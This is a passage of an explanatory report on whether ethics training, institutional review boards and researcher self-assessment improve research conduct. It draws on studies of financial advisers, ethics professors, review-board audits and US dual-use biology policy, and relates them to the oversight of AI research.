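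The outcome measured was misconduct on the adviser's record in BrokerCheck, a public database. Misconduct ranges from failing to tell a client about a risk to forging signatures and stealing money, and about one in 12 people in the industry has some on their record. Clients, employers and regulators supply the evidence, so the result does not depend on whether trained people are more willing to admit misconduct.

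To make the comparison fair, the team compared advisers who worked for the same employer, in the same place, in the same year. For example, two advisers in one branch office in 2014, one who passed the exam in 2009 and one who passed in 2011, would have the same managers, similar clients and the same pressure to meet targets. Advisers who passed the older exam were about one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct in any given year than those who passed the newer one. If four in every 1,000 advisers who passed the newer exam committed misconduct in a year, about three in every 1,000 who passed the older exam did.

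The two advisers still differ in experience, which the team controlled for. They could also differ in character, because the older exam may have kept out people who did not care about ethics without teaching anything to those who passed. Kowaleski and colleagues concluded that neither this kind of selection nor better knowledge of particular rules fully explained the result.

Several of their findings support that view. The change affected the least experienced advisers most and made little or no difference to those with misconduct on record from earlier jobs as representatives. If the old exam had worked mainly as a filter, one would expect it to have excluded the worst of this group too, and it apparently did not. Sutherland thinks that early exposure to ethics, before bad habits form, prepares people to behave well later.

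Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave a firm after a scandal. At Wells Fargo, where staff had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets, they were the most likely to leave after the story broke. Firms that lost more of these advisers in one year were more likely to have a scandal the next. The exam does not teach advisers to resign over a colleague's conduct, so this looks like a change in what they will tolerate.

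The financial crisis could instead explain the difference in misconduct. Many of those who passed before 2010 qualified during the crisis, which may have made them more cautious than people who entered a recovering market, and controls for experience may not capture that. The redesign also replaced every ethics question it removed with a technical one, so some of the extra misconduct could come from advisers who had learned to sell more complicated products.

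The effect is surprisingly large for such a modest change, since ethics was still taught and still made up half of the newer advisers' questions. If teaching less ethics raised misconduct this much, teaching none might raise it further, although the study cannot show that.

This is evidence for teaching ethics, but not for teaching judgement in particular. The exam tested rules and ethics together, and the change cut both. People prepared for the exam by learning material that had right answers, which is closer to rule-based training than to discussing hard cases. Nobody can tell from these records whether the client's-interests principle or the list of prohibited acts accounted for the effect.

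The setting also differs from research. Advisers need a licence, so the exam matters to everyone who takes it. A regulator can punish misconduct, and clients and employers can look up an adviser's record. Ethics teaching may work better where people know that somebody will check their conduct. AI researchers need no licence to train or release a model, and no public register lists those who did so carelessly. The closest parallel in research would be a university that required students to pass an exam before using sensitive data and kept a record of later breaches.

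### Ethics professors, and students who bought less meat

If skill in moral reasoning improved conduct by itself, professors of ethics should behave unusually well. Eric Schwitzgebel, the philosopher who ran the trials on eating meat, has spent years checking whether they do. In *Do Ethicists Steal More Books?* (2009), he counted missing books in academic libraries. Obscure modern ethics books, which mainly professors and advanced students borrow, were about 50% more likely to be missing than comparable philosophy books on other subjects.

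In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust later compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other departments. They looked at voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and eating meat, among other things, and checked some answers against records. The ethicists held stricter views on some questions but did not behave detectably better overall. For example, 60% of them thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, not reliably different from the 45% of professors outside philosophy.

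These studies compare people who chose different careers, so they cannot show how an ethics class affects someone. Perhaps people who find it hard to behave well are drawn to ethics. The results still make it hard to believe that reasoning about right and wrong automatically improves conduct. In Rest's terms, the professors are strong on awareness and reasoning, but this does not seem to give them more motivation or help them act.

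Schwitzgebel's trials with students are more encouraging. In the first, published with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer in 2020, he assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of charitable giving. The meat group read an article arguing for vegetarianism, could watch a related video, and discussed the subject for 50 minutes. The team obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

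The design avoids most of the surveys' problems, because the students did not choose their topic and receipts record what they bought regardless of what they report. However, the class did not practise open-ended judgement, since the article argued for one conclusion and the students could act on it at their next meal. Ordering a different lunch is also a small sacrifice, whereas a doctoral student who decides that a dataset is unethical may lose months of work and annoy a supervisor.

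A university could use the same method to test whether ethics teaching still affects what students do when acting on it is inconvenient. It could give half the discussion groups in a machine learning course a class on consent for data scraped from the web, and the other half a class on something else. It could then check which datasets the students used in their next project, where the easiest one to get had been scraped without consent.

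## What is known about review boards, and how researchers' decisions compare with theirs

A review board can stop a study before anyone is harmed, which an ethics course can't do. But researchers have studied how boards run far more than whether they protect participants.

### What a board does with an application

Suppose Dr Cedar, the psychologist in the Oklahoma test who wants cheek swabs from schoolchildren, has federal funding. He sends his university's board a protocol, the detailed plan of the study, and the consent form for parents. The level of review depends on the risk, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Some low-risk research, such as an anonymous survey, is exempt. One experienced member can review some other studies that carry only minimal risk, meaning no more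 harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or a routine examination. Riskier studies go to the full board.

The full board has at least five members from varied backgrounds. A majority must meet to decide, including at least one who is not a scientist, and members may not review projects in which they have a conflict of interest. They check that the study minimises risks, selects participants fairly, keeps data confidential and tells people enough to decide whether to take part. The board can approve the protocol, require changes or refuse it. It can also later suspend or end its approval if the researcher does not follow its requirements or participants suffer unexpected serious harm, according to the Federal Register (2024).

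A board could therefore make Cedar tell parents that a laboratory will hold genetic data about their child's aggression. It would probably not ask what schools or insurers might do with a genetic test for aggression, because that is outside its remit.

Boards spend much of their time on the consent form. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, although a clearer form does not make a dangerous study safer. Half the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits, and 21% of the reviews of riskier studies did not discuss how to reduce the risk. *Reimagining Human Research Protections* treats this as evidence that the system is deeply flawed. That may be too strong, because a member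 who finds a protocol's risks well controlled has nothing to raise at the meeting.

### What a board does not see once work begins

After a board approves a study, most of what it learns about the study comes from the researcher. Researchers must report unexpected problems, and the full board must review riskier studies again at least once a year. Since a revision of the Common Rule took full effect in 2020, boards no longer have to repeat their review of most minimal-risk studies unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates them.

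A study can go badly wrong without its review board noticing, even when the board is required to monitor it. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes a trial of an antipsychotic drug at a Texas research centre, where a 47-year-old man died in 2002 after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea and a rapid heartbeat. The drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had not made sure that participants were told about them, an omission visible in the documents it approved. The lead researcher had also repeatedly handed control of the trial to a man with no licence to practise medicine in the United States. This happened on the ward, and a yearly review of paperwork could easily miss it.

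Boards also rarely learn how the projects they approve turn out. One of the few studies of these outcomes followed the projects a British committee approved between 1970 and 1978. It found that 43% had finished, 20% had been abandoned and 26% were still running.

### Inspections, and why nobody has measured protection

About 1,800 organisations run the roughly 2,300 review boards in the United States. The FDA inspects boards that review studies of the drugs and devices it regulates, and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) inspects those that review research the health department conducts or supports. GAO found that between 2010 and 2021 the FDA completed about 133 inspections a year, reaching roughly 13% of the organisations. OHRP completed about seven a year, reaching under 1%, and two-thirds of those inspections followed allegations.

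OHRP inspects boards more closely than the FDA does. An FDA inspector reads up to three protocols, the board's written procedures, its membership lists and up to a year of minutes. OHRP sends a team of eight to ten, who read 30 to 50 studies and sit in on a meeting or two. The FDA made its most serious finding in 4% of its inspections, while OHRP found that the board had broken a rule in 52% of its 29 routine inspections. OHRP's closer inspection may explain some of this difference, but breaking any one rule is also a lower threshold than the FDA's most serious finding.

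Neither result is strong evidence of how well a board protects people. The most common faults in the FDA's warning letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures. SACHRP, the federal advisory committee, observes that inspectors are unlikely to report that a board accepted too much risk for too little benefit, because missing paperwork is easier to count. The agencies choose whom to inspect partly by how many protocols each board reviews, a number that boards supply and OHRP does not check. One organisation with eight boards reported the combined total for each of them, so its protocols were counted eight times.

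When inspectors examine a board's ethical judgement, they may struggle to decide whether it was wrong. Between 2004 and 2009, doctors at 22 American sites randomly assigned premature babies to higher or lower levels of oxygen, both within the accepted range, to learn which better prevented an eye disorder that can cause blindness. Fewer babies in the low-oxygen group developed the disorder, but more of them died. In 2013 the federal Office for Human Research Protections found that the consent form approved at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, had left out reasonably foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death. It then put its enforcement on hold until it could issue guidance to boards on what "reasonably foreseeable" means. Ten years later it had not finished that guidance.

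GAO concluded that neither agency had examined whether review protects participants, although official bodies had recommended doing so since 1998. One reason it gives is that no validated measure exists, as with many tests of ethics courses. Another is that a participant's safety also depends on the sponsor, the university and the researcher, which makes the board's contribution hard to isolate. There is also little money for the research. While revising the Common Rule, officials considered a national database of adverse events, meaning any medical harm during a study, whether or not the study caused it. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that it would be a valid measure. A board that reviews cancer trials would look worse than one that reviews diet studies, however well it did its job.

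GAO asked the health department to find better measures of review boards. SACHRP replied in October 2023, calling the existing measures proxies and recommending more money for inspections and for research on measurement. It also warned that a measure can distort what it measures, as when schools teach to a test. A board scored on speed or complete minutes would presumably work faster or keep fuller minutes without getting better at weighing risk.

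Progress since then has been slow. The agencies held a public meeting in October 2024, where a panel discussed four approaches to measuring effectiveness. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented because the department had consulted widely, although the department had adopted no new measure. In December 2025 the department reported that staff cuts were holding back OHRP's efforts to make its register accurate and choose boards to inspect. The FDA has done more. It found that independent boards, which belong to no research institution, reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. The FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least every five years.

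### One study before several boards

Boards that apply the same rules should usually reach similar decisions about the same study. In 2008 GAO investigators tested this by sending three independent boards a protocol for a fictitious device to help women heal after surgery. They also invented a company and a researcher with a forged medical licence. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of high-risk devices. The investigators chose the boards partly because they required little initial paperwork.

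Two of the boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal tests that the protocol mentioned. An employee of that board later called the protocol "junk", and a member of the other said it was the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board voted unanimously to approve it after minor edits, and its minutes describe the device as "probably very safe". The investigators had told this board that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and nobody on the board checked the FDA's public database, which had no record of the clearance. Kutz told Congress that a real company could have used this one approval to begin testing on people.

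The investigators also set up a fake board with a website, a mailbox and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!". A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. The board that had approved the device stopped taking new FDA-regulated studies after the test and later closed.

Three boards are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the investigators looked for boards that were easy to apply to. But the test shows how much can depend on which board an applicant picks. If two careful boards refuse a study and a careless one approves it, the study can go ahead. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with boards in place of researchers.

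Honest applicants also get inconsistent answers. Green and colleagues reported in 2006 that they had submitted one observational study of health services to 43 sites run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed it to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, one exempted it from review, and one rejected it as too risky.

SACHRP defends some of this variation because the principles boards apply can conflict, and two reasonable boards may weigh them differently. Disagreement alone therefore does not show that either is wrong. This defence works for a hard case such as the oxygen trial, but not for the fake device, where one board accepted a false claim it could easily have checked. It also fits Green's study poorly, because the boards differed mostly on which procedure the rules required.

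Since 2020, a rule has required a single board to review each federally funded study that runs at several institutions, which has removed much of this inconsistency. The single board is not necessarily better than the boards it replaces, though. Experts told GAO that the rule makes it more urgent to measure the quality of boards, because universities must now rely on outside boards they have no way of assessing.

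The rule did address the best-documented burden of review. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, found that review was likely to be burdensome only for studies at several centres, which had to go through several local boards. Critics of boards often treat the burden as proven for all research, so their case also has gaps.

### Not shown to work, and shown not to work

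Researchers have published many studies of review boards, but very little of this work examines whether boards protect research participants. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, found 198 empirical studies of ethics review, none of which was a controlled trial. About three-quarters looked at administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions without defining either term.

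An earlier systematic review, by Lura Abbott and Christine Grady in 2011, asked how well American boards function. It concluded that the first need was to clarify what people expect review to achieve, and that data on the risks participants actually experience would help. GAO cites it as one of four reviews that found no validated measure of how well boards protect people. The later reviews suggest that there is still no such measure. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) collects the continuing research on who sits on boards, but a board's membership does not measure how well it protects people.

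So nobody has shown that boards work or that they fail. Showing that they fail would take a comparison in which participants did as well without review as with it. The undercover test, the conflicting decisions and Lidz's meetings show that boards fall short of their own rules, but boards could still do much good. In the undercover test, two of the three boards recognised a dangerous protocol from documents alone, and the investigators, who had written it to be approved, could not answer the boards' questions.

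According to the University of Pennsylvania, which hosts a research consortium on ethics oversight, the burdens of review are well studied but its benefits are not, partly because harms that happened are easier to document than harms that a board prevented. Any tally of boards' successes and failures is therefore likely to make them look worse than they are.

Deterrence would be even harder to observe. A researcher who knows that a committee will read the plan may never propose enrolling his own patients without telling them, and no board will have a record of that. Rejections will be rare whether boards deter bad proposals or approve them. The Dutch survey gives some indirect support for deterrence, since researchers who thought reviewers would probably detect misconduct had lower odds of fabricating data. But those reviewers were not ethics boards, and people may find fabrication harder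 to give up than a badly planned study.

SACHRP also points out that the abuses that led to boards, such as enrolling people without consent, seem to have disappeared or at least lessened. It calls this evidence anecdotal and does not credit boards with all of the improvement. Better education of researchers and greater openness in medicine could also explain it. Review and training arrived over the same decades, so the improvement could be due to either.

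The revised Common Rule moved some kinds of research out of review while researchers' training stayed much the same, which offers a chance to separate the effects of review from those of training. Somebody could compare complaints, consent lapses and data breaches in those kinds of research before and after the change, with studies that still need review as a control group. If nothing got worse, review was probably adding little for that low-risk work. The result would not apply to riskier research, where a board has more problems to catch.

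### When researchers and boards judged the same studies

In one American pilot, researchers and boards independently judged whether the same projects fit certain low-risk categories that are exempt from review. The question was narrow, but the pilot comes closer than anything above to comparing self-assessment with review.

The regulations do not require that someone other than the researcher decide whether a study is exempt. OHRP has long recommended against letting researchers decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest. Many universities follow that advice, and Georgetown University's *Exempt Research* states that only the board's staff may decide. However, Loe and Winkelman found that many institutions had no clearly stated policy on exempt research.

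The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a group of ten federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal money, thought an online form might make researchers' decisions reliable. The form's developers based it on OHRP's flowcharts. Between 2014 and 2017, ten universities put 542 studies through it, and each university's board independently reviewed the same studies. The developers report in the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* that the form took researchers less than 15 minutes on average.

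The form fully processed only 264 of the 542 studies, and it agreed with the board on 81% of those 264. The table covers all 542. The article gives the totals of 542, 264 and 120, and the other counts are calculated from its percentages.

| What happened to the study | Studies | Share of all 542 |
|---|---|---|
| The form flagged it for closer review | about 158 | 29% |
| The form flagged an anomaly in the answers | 120 | 22% |
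| The form gave a decision and the board agreed | about 214 | 39% |
| The form gave a decision and the board disagreed | about 50 | 9% |

Most of the studies flagged for closer review were ones the developers intended the form to pass on to a person. They involved children, prisoners, or a researcher with power over the participants, such as a teacher studying students.

The 120 anomalies are more worrying. The answers suggested that researchers were having trouble with the official definitions of "research" and "human subjects". A researcher who gets those wrong may conclude that the rules do not apply. More than a fifth of the studies had this problem, even though the researchers were taking part in a test of review and so were not trying to evade it.

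The developers argue that the true agreement rate might be as high as 94%. They attribute at least ten of the 50 or so disagreements to universities that demanded stricter review than the regulations require, and up to 23 more to researchers who misunderstood the exempt categories. Counting all 33 as agreements raises the rate from 81% to 94%.

The first adjustment is fair because the form followed the federal rules and the board did not. The second is hard to accept if the question is whether researchers can judge their own studies, because a researcher's misunderstanding is the kind of error the pilot was meant to detect. Making only the first adjustment gives about 85%. The higher figure is better read as an estimate of what the form could achieve if researchers understood its questions, perhaps through clearer wording or some training.

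Even 85% is difficult to interpret without knowing how many of the studies were plainly exempt. If the form and the board had each exempted 90% of studies at random, they would have agreed 82% of the time by chance. If each had exempted 60%, chance agreement would have been 52%, and 85% would be impressive. The direction of the errors also matters, because sending an exempt study to the board only wastes some time, whereas a study that is wrongly exempted may never be reviewed.

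The pilot also showed that the form did not adequately screen for sensitive information, such as drug use or crime, in studies that recorded who the participants were. The developers added questions on this and moved the questions that rule a study out to the beginning. At a demonstration, an ineligible researcher found out in under four minutes. The developers also explained more fully the two definitions that had caused trouble. The new version covers only surveys, interviews, classroom research and existing data. The developers then began a second comparison with human reviewers. According to Temple University's *IRB Wizard*, universities would be allowed to adopt the form if that comparison succeeded.

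Some universities now use such forms. Iowa State University's *Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) warns that the result is correct only if every answer is accurate, and it bars any team with a conflict of interest related to the study. This rule excludes the obvious conflicts, but not the interest every researcher has in starting sooner.

### What the agreement does and does not mean

Agreement with a board does not show that a researcher behaves well. The pilot used the board's decision as the right answer, but boards disagree with one another, so a researcher who disagrees with one may sometimes be right. The decision is also about a legal category, and a researcher can classify an interview study correctly and then leave the recordings on an unlocked laptop. Nobody followed the studies to see how the participants fared.

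The pilot researchers also presumably knew that the board would look at the same study, so they had little to gain by slanting their answers. Researchers using the form to clear their own studies might behave differently. The developers address this by letting the board see which studies researchers have cleared, so that it can check some of them. This design would be sensible for AI research too. A team could clear its own routine projects if somebody else audited a sample.

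A guided form also leaves researchers little room for judgement. Its questions are about facts, such as whether the study involves prisoners, and the rules determine the decision from the answers. The researcher never has to decide whether the study is worth its risks. The pilot therefore tested whether researchers can apply rules with help, which is closer to what rule-based training teaches than to the "being reasonable" of the Oxford students. Its result is encouraging for decisions that rules can settle, but it does not support leaving other decisions to researchers, and it suggests some caution even about the simple ones. A machine learning group that scrapes posts from a public website, for example, would have to work out whether it was studying human subjects, which depends on the same definitions that researchers in the pilot found difficult.

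### Comparing judgements of risk

It is harder to compare a researcher's own estimate of a study's risk with a board's, and researchers often give the board little to compare. *Risk Assessment of Medical Study Procedures* (Happo, Keränen and colleagues, 2020) examined 349 protocols submitted to an ethics committee, along with the information sheets for participants. The protocols assessed the risk of only 26% of the studies' 1,510 procedures, and covered physical risks six times as often as psychological ones. Many of the gaps may concern familiar procedures, such as taking blood, that researchers did not think worth explaining. The neglect of psychological risk is harder to excuse, and resembles the blind spots that the Oklahoma course tries to correct.

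Researchers sometimes err towards more oversight. An official at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia told Young (2019) that some researchers apply for expedited review when their study could be exempt (*Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs*). This suggests that self-interest doesn't drive every misjudgement, though a researcher who doesn't know the rules may also choose the safer option.

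Some institutions use researchers' answers to a questionnaire to decide how much review a project gets. *A risk screening tool for ethical appraisal of evidence-generating initiatives* describes the one used by Public Health Ontario, a Canadian agency. A project that scores zero needs no review, but the ethics office keeps a record of it and audits such projects from time to time. A project that scores one goes to a single reviewer, and a project that scores two needs a full application and at least two reviewers. Three experts set the scores by trying a draft on three imaginary projects and discussing their differences until they agreed. That makes the scale reasonable, but it does not show whether researchers with a deadline would give the same answers as the experts.

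One American board gave staff a form for certifying that a project was routine quality improvement and not research, and *Self-Certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* reports a "stunning drop" in formal submissions. The drop does not show that staff classified their projects correctly, because submissions would also have fallen if some of the certified projects had really been research.

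Kolstoe, Durning and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking Research Methodology by Risk*, asked members of ethics committees to rank research methods by risk. Giving the same list to researchers who use those methods would show whether they rate their own methods as safer than committees do, as the Swedish survey of researchers' self-ratings suggests they would.

A mock protocol with known flaws would allow a better test. GAO already lists mock protocols among the ways to measure boards, and the fake device was in effect one of these. A university could write a plausible AI project with, say, five planted problems, such as photographs collected without consent and a plan to release a model that reveals private data. It could send the project to several boards, to researchers who had taken a judgement-based course and to researchers who had not, and count the problems each found. The test would then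 have a known right answer, which real studies lack. The researchers would be judging a stranger's project, with no degree or grant depending on it, so the test would measure their skill but not the effect of their conflict of interest.

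## Dual-use biology: researchers who must flag their own dangerous work

Boards that protect research participants do not consider what others might later do with the results. Since 2012, the US government has tried to ensure that someone does this in biology, and scientists have had to help judge their own work. That makes dual-use biology the nearest precedent for AI research. A dangerous microbe, like a dangerous model, would mostly harm people who neither took part in the research nor agreed to it. The researcher is also often the first person able to notice the danger.

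An accident in Australia shows why researchers must flag their own dangerous work. Researchers looking for a way to control mice altered a mousepox virus, and it killed even some mice vaccinated against mousepox. A committee reading the plan would probably not have expected this. Once the mice died, only the laboratory knew about the result, and the researchers had to decide what to do about it. They chose to publish it, in 2001.

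Dual-use biology is an imperfect precedent for AI research because making a dangerous microbe takes samples, equipment and a secure laboratory, which an inspector can visit, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. But oversight has a similar gap in both fields. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes American oversight as a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance. It generally does not cover privately funded work, apart from the rules on who may hold certain dangerous agents.

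### Two bird flu papers, judged after the experiments

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

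Both men argued that the work was worth doing because health officials could learn from it which changes in wild viruses to watch for, and because it countered the doubts of experts who thought H5N1 could never spread this way. They also recognized the danger. In November 2011 the journal *Science* quoted Fouchier calling his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

Biosafety officials had already reviewed how the laboratories would contain the virus. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, the federal committee that advises on misuse, first looked at the work in autumn 2011. By then both teams had finished their experiments and submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work.

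The advice was hard to follow because health officials in countries with H5N1 outbreaks might need the missing details, and the government had no practical way to share them with those officials alone. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day halt to this kind of experiment. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization, made up largely of flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full.

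The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers. Fouchier's revision made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus. The board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months. The halt lasted about a year, until January 2013. A month later, the government released two documents setting out new policies for work on H5N1 and other dangerous agents, Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

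The two team leaders had noticed the danger and thought the benefits outweighed it, although the case is often cited as a failure of scientists to police themselves. In Rest's terms, they had awareness but reasoned differently from the board, so a course that only taught them to spot dual-use problems would have changed little. Restraint by one team would not have kept the result secret either, because the other team had it too, another instance of the unilateralist's curse.

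The advisory board reached opposite conclusions about much the same findings within four months, and a third of the members who voted still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. It also got involved only when the remaining question was what to print, and it has no legal power to restrict anything. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) concluded that intervening early in a project is more appropriate, and likely to be more effective, than intervening at publication. By then, the knowledge exists, colleagues may have heard it, and American free-speech law limits what the government can stop.

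The voluntary halt shows that researchers in a field can restrain themselves for a year. But they called it after a public controversy, when the viruses already existed, and no outsider could have enforced it.

### Who decides, from 2012 to 2026

The government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern on 29 March 2012, as the advisory board met to review the flu papers a second time. "Of concern" means that others could directly misapply the results to threaten public health, farming or national security. The policy required the agencies that funded research to look for such work among their own projects. They had to check for projects that combined any of 15 agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, with any of seven kinds of experiment.

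The *United States Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use* (2014) extended oversight duties to universities, on the grounds that they know best what happens in their own laboratories. Each university working with the listed agents had to set up a committee, called an institutional review entity, to judge whether a project was of concern. Investigators had to submit any work with those agents to the committee.

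The list left the investigator with a fairly simple task, because scientists know whether they are working with Ebola virus, but it also left a lot out. Before settling the policy, the government asked the public whether to widen its scope. According to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014), 11 of the 18 comments on this point favored keeping or narrowing the scope, and seven favored expanding it. Two supported covering experiments done entirely on a computer. The government kept the short list, partly because reviewing dual-use research was new to many universities.

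The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) required the principal investigator, who leads the project, to make the first assessment of whether a proposal fell within the policy and to tell the funding agency if it might. If the agency was considering funding the work, the university's committee then checked the investigator's assessment, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The agency verified the committee's decision. For experiments that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic, a panel in the agency's parent department also had to review the proposal. An investigator who unexpectedly got such a result had to stop, notify the agency and the university, and contact the committee.

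That policy had a longer list of agents but still omitted some, including the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the Trump administration suspended the policy before it could take effect in May 2025. An executive order that May called for a stricter replacement, and two days later the NIH stopped considering new grants for work that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

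The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July. It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and could seriously harm society. These include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. "Potential" cases, which might produce such a result, can be funded only after a single new federal board has reviewed them. The policy also restricts research in certain foreign countries.

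| Policy | Who looks first | Who else judges | Which agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The funding agency | Nobody else under this policy | 15 listed agents and toxins |
| 2014 | The investigator, who takes work with listed agents to the university's committee | The committee, alongside the agency's own review | The same 15 |
| 2024 | The investigator, who assesses the proposal | The committee, the agency and, for possible pandemic pathogens, a department panel | A longer list, plus any potential pandemic pathogen |
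| 2026 | The investigator, who signs a written attestation | The committee, the agency and, for potential cases, a federal board | Any biological agent |

Investigators must still judge their own work under central review. Before applying for federal money, they must decide whether a project meets either definition and confirm their answer in writing. If they think it might, they and the university's committee do a first analysis of the risks and benefits. If the agency is interested, they do a full analysis, with a plan that includes changes to the experiment. The board then aims to make a recommendation within 90 days, and the agency decides. The board's members will include microbiologists, doctors, ethicists and security officials, who must have no conflicts of interest. The university's committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest in the research,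 though they may all be the applicant's colleagues.

Investigators must also keep evaluating the work after it starts. If it may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and notify the committee, the university's designated contact and the agency within 24 hours. An investigator who fails to report an unexpected case, whether through oversight or concealment, can lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

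The investigator's task is also harder than it was in 2014. The 2026 policy describes itself as a move from lists to a risk-based approach. Suppose a microbiologist studying why a tuberculosis drug stops working plans to make a harmless-looking change to the bacterium that may leave it resistant to the drug. Neither the 2014 list nor the 2024 one included tuberculosis. Under the 2026 policy, resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes, so the microbiologist must estimate whether the change has the "potential" to cause it, meaning that experts would expect resistance with a non-trivial likelihood, not merely that it is technically possible. The microbiologist must then judge whether the resistant strain could cause something like a surge in hospital admissions that the health system could not handle. A footnote adds that the possible benefit for new treatments should count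 too.

Two good scientists could answer these questions differently. Researchers in the pilot of the online form for exempt studies struggled with simpler definitions than these. The 2026 policy therefore relies more on the researcher's judgement, while giving the final say to people further from the laboratory.

The policy does less about publication, the question that divided people over H5N1. It suggests, but does not require, that journals consider stricter review of papers on potential cases. It also does not cover purely computational research, even the use of software to design a new form of an agent, unless the work involves certain foreign countries or institutions. The review applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring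 AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects.

Nobody can yet say how well the new system works. As of mid-November 2026, NIH was still working on its own requirements, according to *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a list Harvard Medical School keeps for its researchers. Universities have until January 2027 to set up their committees. UCLA has told its investigators that they do not need to act immediately but should watch for current or future work that could produce one of the outcomes.

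### Whether scientists recognise dangerous work

Every dual-use policy since 2014 has relied on investigators to notice when their own work could be dangerous, so it matters how well they do this. Most of the research on this question concerns scientists' awareness and attitudes.

The best-known work is by Brian Rappert, a sociologist, and Malcolm Dando, a specialist in biological weapons control. In the mid-2000s they ran seminars for life scientists, first at British universities and later in other countries. Participants discussed whether researchers should have done and published experiments such as the mousepox one. In the first British seminars, Rappert and Dando found little sign that participants saw bioweapons as a substantial threat, thought that life science research contributed to that threat, or knew about the debate over dual-use research. Few knew much about the treaty that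 bans biological weapons.

These seminars show what scientists had thought about before anyone raised the subject. They did not test whether scientists could recognise dangerous work themselves, because the organisers had already chosen the troubling experiments. A scientist might know the treaty well and still miss the danger in a favourite project, or be alarmed by a virus that defeats a vaccine without ever having heard of the treaty.

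A 2009 survey by the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science asked American life scientists what kinds of experiments they did and whether they thought their own research had dual-use potential. Among those who reported doing the kinds of work that most concerned the federal advisory board, fewer than half thought it did. The board's categories are a loose standard for checking the scientists' judgement, because an experiment can fall into one of them and still be harmless. Most of the scientists invited did not reply.

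The same survey found that about 15% of respondents had changed their behavior because of dual-use concerns, for example by avoiding a project or collaboration or by being more guarded about results. Some scientists therefore restrain themselves without a rule requiring it, but the survey cannot show whether they avoided the right projects.

In 2017 a National Academies committee concluded from existing evidence that most life scientists had little awareness of biosecurity, which concerns theft and deliberate misuse. It also found that universities rarely taught the subject systematically. Students usually encountered it only if they worked with the most tightly regulated agents, and even then their training was mainly about biosafety, or preventing accidents. The committee's report praised some programmes at institutions that handle certain pathogens, and suggested that extending them would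 help researchers take more responsibility.

The people who support investigators also concentrate on accidents. In March and April 2024, just before the government issued that year's policy, a survey of biosafety and biosecurity professionals drew 541 replies from 1,096 people, 520 of them in the United States. Of the 295 US respondents who said how they divided their time, 205 spent most of it on biosafety and 17 on biosecurity. About one in eight of those who answered did not know whether their workplace did research covered by the dual-use policy, and about the same proportion did not know whether it did work that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens.

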